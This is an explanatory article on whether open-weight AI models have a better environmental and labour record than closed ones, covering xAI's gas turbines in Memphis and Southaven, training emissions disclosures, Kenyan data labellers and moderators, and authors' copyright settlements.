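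If every data centre in the world used water at Google's rate, the total for 2025 would be about 0.56 cubic kilometres. People withdraw roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, so "AI is draining the world's water" is a poor argument. The effect on any one town depends on how much water its own supply can spare, which can't be worked out from global averages.

In Memphis, xAI responded to worries about its water consumption by promising a water recycling plant, on which it was spending $80 million, according to Fortune (2025). More recently, Mississippi's regulators say the company started building data centre facilities without the permits required by state water pollution law. The company has told investors the penalties could reach $6.1 million, according to *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (Daily Press, 2026).

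### The gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented local dispute is over xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. The company, now part of SpaceX, develops the closed model Grok.

xAI began installing gas turbines at Colossus 1 in 2024 without air permits, and in January 2025 it applied for a permit for 15. In April, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents groups opposed to the turbines, photographed 35. The mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images showed more than 30, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The county approved 15 that July, and xAI removed the others.

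For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental agency told the company it needed no permit as long as the turbines stayed on trailers and each ran for less than twelve months. The fleet grew from 18 turbines in August 2025 to 46 in May 2026 and 69 in July. Rozier (2026) reports in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that xAI gave the state no advance notice of the additions, and that the agency said none was required. By July the turbines could generate about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes.

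On 30 July the state and an xAI subsidiary agreed to a timetable for removing them. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists every turbine:

| Turbines | Capacity | Control for nitrogen oxides | Must stop by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 290 MW | Water injection | August 2026 |
| 2 | 55 MW | Water injection | Mid-December 2026 |
| 14 | 231 MW | Catalyst | 31 December 2026 |
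| 42 | 1,200 MW | Water injection | March to July 2027 |

Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help to form smog. A catalyst removes most of them from the exhaust. Injecting water cools the flame so that fewer form, but generally leaves more in the exhaust than a catalyst does. From January 2027, the only temporary turbines still allowed to run will be ones the state did not list as having a catalyst. The order also requires emissions tests only for the 14 turbines with catalysts. xAI says it is investing in new controls for the mobile turbines and removing them rapidly. The first 11 were gone by late August, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*.

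#### What the measurements found

Early measurements around Colossus 1 were mostly reassuring. University of Memphis researchers used the company's own emissions figures to model the air in two nearby neighbourhoods, and predicted that fine particles would rise by about 1% in an area where levels were already above the national limit. The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* reports that satellite data showed no significant change. But a University of Tennessee analysis commissioned by TIME found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels rose by 79% right beside the site and 9% in the neighbourhood of Boxtown, although average levels rose by only 3%.

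These results are compatible, because one group studied fine particles and the other found brief surges in a different pollutant that barely affected that pollutant's average. The city's own tests covered only two days in June, which is weak evidence for a firm conclusion. According to MLK50, the city described the findings in its news release as both "only a snapshot in time" and "definitive and reassuring".

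The evidence from Southaven is much worse for xAI. Lee (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used data from two satellites and found that nitrogen dioxide above the area rose by about half as the turbine fleet expanded. This was the most unusual increase since 2020 at any of 656 US urban locations. About 116,000 people live in the affected area. Most of them are Black, and two-thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines.

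Another power station, 1.5 kilometres from the turbines, was also a possible source. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) checked that station's emissions records and found that it released only about 20 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, too little to explain the change. Slightly weaker winds couldn't explain it either. The researchers estimated that xAI's turbines without catalysts emitted 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour.

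A satellite measures all the gas between the ground and the upper atmosphere, not just what people breathe. The affected area has no regulatory nitrogen dioxide monitor, and the nearest recently active one is about 25 kilometres away. The pollution is well established, but nobody has measured how much illness it has caused.

#### The lawsuit and the permanent plant

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that the site is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. The complaint covered 27 turbines that could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The alleged total has since passed 5,000 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. This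 allegation is at least plausible, because at the emission rate estimated from space, the turbines without catalysts would emit 5,000 tons a year if they averaged about 560 megawatts, a little over a third of their July capacity.

xAI argued that it had relied on Mississippi's view of the law. The US Justice Department intervened on its side, saying that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court rejected the department's attempt to end the case on 19 October. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines don't qualify for the exemption for "mobile sources", reports Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. That was a serious defeat for xAI, but the ruling only allowed the lawsuit to proceed. It didn't order the company to switch anything off.

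A separate permit allows xAI to build 41 permanent turbines at the site. The state's permit board upheld it after a hearing on 9–10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). State officials say their modelling shows the area will stay within national air quality standards, Our Tupelo reports. A study released by SELC (2026) estimates the health damage at tens of millions of dollars. Both claims could be right, because air that meets the legal standard can still make people ill.

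Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that the permanent plant could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to xAI's application. The permit would make the plant legal and better controlled than the trailers, but at its full 1.2 gigawatts the plant would still emit about 520 grams per kilowatt-hour, a third above the American average.

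The Southaven case shows how badly a developer in a hurry can treat its neighbours. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, since most data centre developers would rather connect to the grid.

### Do companies conceal the figures?

The complaint is fair in xAI's case. Outsiders discovered the 35 turbines at Colossus 1, and Gaffney reports that the 69 turbines in Southaven were more than double the number the company had acknowledged. The fleet's hourly emissions aren't publicly reported, so researchers had to estimate them from space.

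Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon publish long environmental reports every year, but the main problem with these reports is what they leave out. Company-wide totals don't show how much electricity was used to train a particular model or which town supplied the water. The IEA wants more systematic disclosure because it can't forecast energy demand well without it.

Companies that publish their models' weights don't always disclose the models' environmental impact. In Stanford's 2025 transparency index, ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about their models' energy use, carbon emissions or water use. The ten included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as the open-weight developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

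### Are open-weight models any cleaner?

Some open-weight developers have disclosed more about training, though the best figures are old.

| Model | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 family (Meta, 2024) | 39.3 million chip-hours; 11,390 tonnes of carbon on the location basis, zero on the market basis |
| Gemma 2 family (Google, 2024) | About 1,250 tonnes for the main training stage |
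| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral, 2024) | 20,400 tonnes and 281,000 cubic metres of water, including 18 months of use |
| DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 2.8 million chip-hours, but no energy or emissions figure |

Anyone can download all four models. The best-known training emissions figure for a closed model is 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for OpenAI's GPT-3, which comes from a 2021 paper led by researchers at Google. Google has disclosed more about its open-weight Gemma models than about its commercial Gemini models.

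The rows aren't comparable because Mistral counted hardware manufacture and use of the model, while DeepSeek's chip-hours leave out its earlier experiments. The figures also predate a large increase in scale. At 700 watts per chip, training the Llama 3.1 family took about 27.5 gigawatt-hours, which the power plant xAI is building could generate in 23 hours.

Supporters of open weights argue that one published model saves other companies from training their own. If a release on the scale of Llama 3.1 spared nine companies a similar training run, it would avoid about 102,500 tonnes of location-based emissions. But free copies can also increase total use. At roughly 58 grams per coding-agent task, 1.8 billion extra tasks would cancel the saving. Five million people running one task a day would reach that total in a year. It would take nearly 800 billion short chat answers to cancel the same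 saving.

That calculation probably overstates both the savings from open weights and the extra use they cause. Most companies without a free model would pay for Claude or Gemini instead of training their own, and a closed service also spreads its training over millions of users. Many of the agent tasks would have run on a closed model anyway. The saving from open weights is clearest for developers who need to alter a model in ways no closed service permits and would otherwise have to train one from scratch.

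The IEA's figures are a reason to take extra use from efficiency gains seriously. It says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. Efficiency gains may not have caused all of that growth, but they clearly haven't been enough to stop it.

Distillation makes some open-weight models look cleaner than they are. A developer that trains a small model on the answers of a large one may report only the small model's energy use. If Chinese laboratories learned as much from Claude as Anthropic's Dario Amodei alleges, some of Claude's training footprint should be counted toward their models too. There is no agreed way to divide that footprint, and assigning all of it to every model trained on Claude's answers would count the same electricity many times.

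Switching to an open-weight model doesn't necessarily mean leaving the companies that people complain about, either. The disputed power plants in Louisiana are for Meta, which developed Muse Spark Open, and Ergo comes from Amazon, one of the world's largest data centre operators. The strongest open-weight models come from China, where coal still supplies about half of the electricity. Generating a kilowatt-hour there causes roughly 550 grams of emissions on average, slightly more than it would at xAI's permanent gas plant. Z.ai and Moonshot may have trained their models somewhere cleaner, but customers can't tell. Choosing a host on a cleaner grid doesn't change the emissions from that training.

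## Does choosing open weights avoid the labour problems of large AI developers?

Workers write and rank answers to train language models, and some spend their days reading descriptions of rape and murder to help train filters that detect such content. The best-known complaints about this work concern OpenAI, Google and Meta, and some people give up ChatGPT or Gemini because of them. Switching to an open-weight model does not necessarily avoid these problems, because Meta also publishes weights and outsiders know very little about who does this work for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot.

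### Where people work on a model

| Stage | What people do | Common complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting material | Write the books, articles and code, or draw the pictures, that a developer copies | No consent or payment |
| Cleaning it | Label violent, sexual or hateful samples so that a classifier can find the rest | Psychological harm |
| Writing examples | Write good answers for the model to imitate | Low or irregular pay |
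| Ranking | Compare answers and pick the better one | Low pay, and projects that end without warning |
| Testing | Try to make the model misbehave | Psychological harm |
| Running a service | Review conversations that the filters flag | Psychological harm |

Developers usually train a second model on the rankings to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions to reward the main model. A few thousand workers can therefore influence the replies that millions of people get.

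Only the last stage depends on how people use the model. If a hospital hosts GLM itself, no provider's staff read its flagged conversations, but the hospital still benefits from all the work people did before Z.ai published the weights.

The safety and labour arguments can also conflict. People usually have to read disturbing text to build a good filter, so a developer that neglects safety may harm fewer workers. AI can do part of this work. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic described in 2022, a model judges whether answers are harmful by comparing them with written principles, but people still ranked the answers for helpfulness.

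### The workers who labelled text for ChatGPT

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco with staff in Kenya. About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT and to help clean its training data. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour.

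Sama disputed parts of this, saying that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax and that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and team leaders. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama put the number at 70. The lowest wage Sama gave was slightly below the $1.52 minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, though the comparison is rough if that minimum is before tax.

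All four workers Perrigo interviewed described lasting mental harm, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that staff could see a licensed therapist at any time, alone or in a group. Four anonymous interviews can't show how common the harm was. The wage figures are stronger evidence because Perrigo also saw payslips and internal documents.

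OpenAI could easily have paid the workers more. The contracts were worth about $200,000, which covers about 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Paying the workers another $5 an hour would have cost about $80,000. When Perrigo's article came out, OpenAI was reportedly discussing an investment that would value it at $29 billion.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked it to collect images in some illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Employees remembered their managers giving a different reason, a TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook. Most labellers moved to other work without their monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and some lost their jobs. One said the staff had told Sama that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

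### Who is responsible?

OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for its own workers' pay and mental health care. But OpenAI chose the text and agreed the price, which limited what Sama could pay. Contractors often hire smaller companies or recruit freelancers through a website, and the workers may never learn which model they are training.

Kenyan judges have gone unusually far in holding the client responsible, though in cases about Facebook's content moderators, whose work mostly wasn't training AI. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and its contractor Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, union busting and poor mental health support. In March 2023, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal and alleged that Meta had told its next contractor not to hire them. Meta argued that it wasn't based in Kenya and didn't employ the moderators.

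The labour court rejected both arguments. Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, explains that the court held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) says this was probably the first ruling of its kind in the world, but Foxglove is a British nonprofit that supports the moderators. The ruling was interim, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases go to trial without deciding whether the allegations of trafficking and unfair dismissal were true.

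The labour court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed its decisions, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). The court later ruled for 187 former moderators, according to a late April summary in Ground News' *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026). The summary doesn't mention compensation, so it isn't clear how much they won. Another 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $28 million, from Meta and Sama (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

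In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the group's complaint that workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits distances itself.

More than 150 moderators who had worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union in May 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Their bargaining position is weak because so many jobs depend on a few foreign clients. In April 2026 Meta ended a large contract with Sama, which had stopped moderating Facebook by then but still labelled AI data for Meta. Sama announced 1,108 layoffs, the American broadcaster WHIO reported. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Kenya's government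 has reason to keep such clients happy, and that Sama took the problem to the president when the moderators sued.

### Disputes in other countries

In the United States, former workers sued Scale AI, one of the largest data-work companies, in December 2024 and January 2025. They alleged underpayment and, in one case, psychological harm from disturbing material. In May 2025 a law firm sued Scale AI's competitor Surge AI, alleging that it wrongly classified workers as independent contractors to avoid paying them what employees are owed.

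SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, cites similar complaints from Filipino workers who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars and said Scale AI paid them less than the legal minimum. It also cites reports that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rated and improved Gemini's answers, fired workers in 2025 after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. Google responded that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the workers and were responsible for their conditions, much as OpenAI had said about Sama.

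Several of these disputes involve suppliers to Meta, which publishes model weights. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its founder to lead Meta's AI work. That November another supplier, Mercor, reportedly ended a Meta project with about 5,000 contractors and offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21. In January 2026 workers at Covalen in Dublin, whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike. Sama's clients have included Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, so the same supplier's workers can contribute to both closed and open-weight models.

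The most systematic independent ratings come from Fairwork (2025), a research network backed by the University of Oxford and the WZB research centre in Berlin. It scored 16 online work platforms, including Scale AI's Remotasks and Amazon Mechanical Turk, on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Most fell short of basic standards, according to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most basic labour*. In an earlier round, Remotasks scored 1 out of 10, Mechanical Turk scored 0, and the best platforms scored 5. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, a score of 10 means only that a platform meets minimum standards.

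Fairwork also assesses individual contractors, and its 2025 report on the labelling company Appen lists improvements that Appen made. But customers can't use a contractor's rating to tell which model has the better labour record, because developers rarely name their contractors.

### Books and pictures

Writers and artists have a different complaint. Developers copied their work without hiring them or asking permission.

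The largest settlement so far is Anthropic's, with authors whose books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. Earlier in the case, Judge William Alsup had separated legally bought books, which companies could use for training, from pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). On 20 July 2026 another judge approved a payment of $1.5 billion. The main terms are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026):

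- The fund pays about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, less costs and fees. The copyright owners, often an author and a publisher, share the money.
- It covers only listed books with a US copyright registration made in time.
- The owners give up claims over Anthropic's past copying, up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over what its models write and over anything it has done since.

Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. By April, owners had claimed 91% of the listed books. Several appeals followed the approval (Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026)).

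The settlement pays for downloading and copying the books, though news reports often describe it as payment for training Claude on them, as Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) does. Anthropic has told the court that neither library was in the training data of any language model it released commercially. Because of the settlement, that statement remains untested at trial. The settlement also sets no precedent for other AI companies, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes.

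The listed authors did fairly well, since $3,000 is four times the legal minimum of $750. Many others aren't covered and get nothing, such as a Kenyan novelist who never registered a book in the United States. Under Alsup's ruling, a company can also buy one copy of a novel and train on it without asking the author.

Open-weight developers have also used pirated books and been sued by authors and artists. Authors sued Meta for using pirated books to train Llama. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training itself because the authors had made the wrong arguments, but he wrote that the ruling did not mean Meta's conduct was lawful. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on DeepSeek-VL, a downloadable model that reads images, lists about a million e-books from the pirate site Anna's Archive among the sources of its training data. The best-known lawsuit by artists is partly about Stable Diffusion,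 an image generator with public weights.

Published weights can also make it harder to remedy harm. If a court ordered Meta to withdraw Llama, the company couldn't fully comply, because other people already have copies. Authors would struggle to collect $1.5 billion from a Chinese start-up with few assets in America.

### What open-weight developers disclose about workers

Technical reports from the main open-weight developers show that all of them have used human work or datasets that other people prepared, though the reports in the table cover older models.

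| Developer | Model | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 (2023) | People made more than a million comparisons between answers |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B (2023) | The chat version learned from public collections of instructions |
| DeepSeek | V3 (2024) | Annotators checked some of the training answers |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 (2025) | Human feedback was one of several training signals |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (2025) | Annotators helped to prepare training examples |

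DeepSeek discloses slightly more than the others by crediting about 30 data annotators by name. That may mean it employs them directly, which could be better than outsourcing, but the credits don't show what they had to read. None of the five reports gives the workers' wages or hours. Closed developers don't disclose much more. In the first edition of Stanford's transparency index, in 2023, ten developers, both open and closed, earned an average of 17% of the points available for disclosing labour practices.

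No exposé of data work at Z.ai or Moonshot compares with TIME's report on OpenAI, but this is very weak evidence of good conditions. Perrigo needed internal documents and employees willing to talk, and he had good reason to look because ChatGPT was suddenly famous. The Kenyan moderators had a court that would hear their case and lawyers prepared to spend years on it. In China, reporters have less freedom and the law doesn't allow independent unions. Rest of World reported in 2023 that Chinese vocational schools were supplying student interns to label data for low pay. This doesn't show that DeepSeek or Z.ai used them, but it is a reason not to assume that those companies' data workers are better off than Sama's.

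Someone who switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek over labour conditions moves from a developer with a documented bad record to one whose record is mostly unknown. Switching to Meta's Muse Spark Open for the same reason makes even less sense.

### Does distillation avoid the work?

A developer can reduce the need for data workers by training its model on another model's answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers had an OpenAI model produce 52,000 examples for less than $500 and used them to turn Meta's Llama into an assistant called Alpaca. Paying people $12.50 an hour to write the examples, at five minutes each, would have cost about $54,000.

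Alpaca still depended on human labour because it learned to imitate early assistants that OpenAI had trained on examples and rankings from about 40 contractors. The contractors earned nothing more from this. If Chinese developers have distilled Claude and ChatGPT on a large scale, as Anthropic alleges, GLM and Kimi also depend on some of the same hidden work, though nobody can say how much. People who switch to them from Claude because of how its developer treats workers might then still be using what those workers produced.

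The best labour argument for downloading a model such as GLM is that a free copy gives its developer, Z.ai, no money, whereas a Claude subscription helps to pay for Anthropic's next round of data work. But Z.ai still benefits from the model's popularity, and a person who pays nothing has little influence over how the company treats anyone. A bank that spends millions on Claude could ask Anthropic to name its contractors and set a minimum wage. If the bank left instead, the contractors might have less work, and the workers at Sama had wanted the work to continue.

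Some training methods need less human labour without copying another model. DeepSeek taught R1-Zero to reason by rewarding answers that a computer could check, such as solutions to maths problems, with no human examples of the reasoning. Closed developers can use this method too. It works less well for qualities that a computer can't easily check, such as whether a reply to a grieving person is kind.

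### Are fully open projects better?

Some fully open projects have a much better record because outsiders can see where the data came from. By 2023, more than 13,000 volunteers had written and rated about 161,000 messages for OpenAssistant. At Databricks, over 5,000 employees wrote the 15,000 examples used to train Dolly, an early open assistant. Volunteers can stop whenever they like, but they work for free, and the people who can afford to do that aren't representative of those who will use the model. Most of the OpenAssistant contributors who answered a survey were young men.

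Developers who document their training data may still use people's work without consent. EleutherAI trained Pythia on a public collection called the Pile, which included nearly 200,000 pirated books. Because the collection was public, a journalist could build a search tool that let authors check for their own work. Authors had to sue Anthropic to get the same information. Ai2's Olmo models also have well-documented data, but some of it comes from closed models. Ai2 used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge many of the answers for Tülu 3, the training recipe it adapted for Olmo 2, so Olmo 2 also depends on the hidden work behind GPT-4o.

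In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. They used it to train two models with seven billion weights each, which performed about as well as the same-size version of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. So for now, anyone who wants a model trained only on such text has to accept one far weaker than GLM or Claude.
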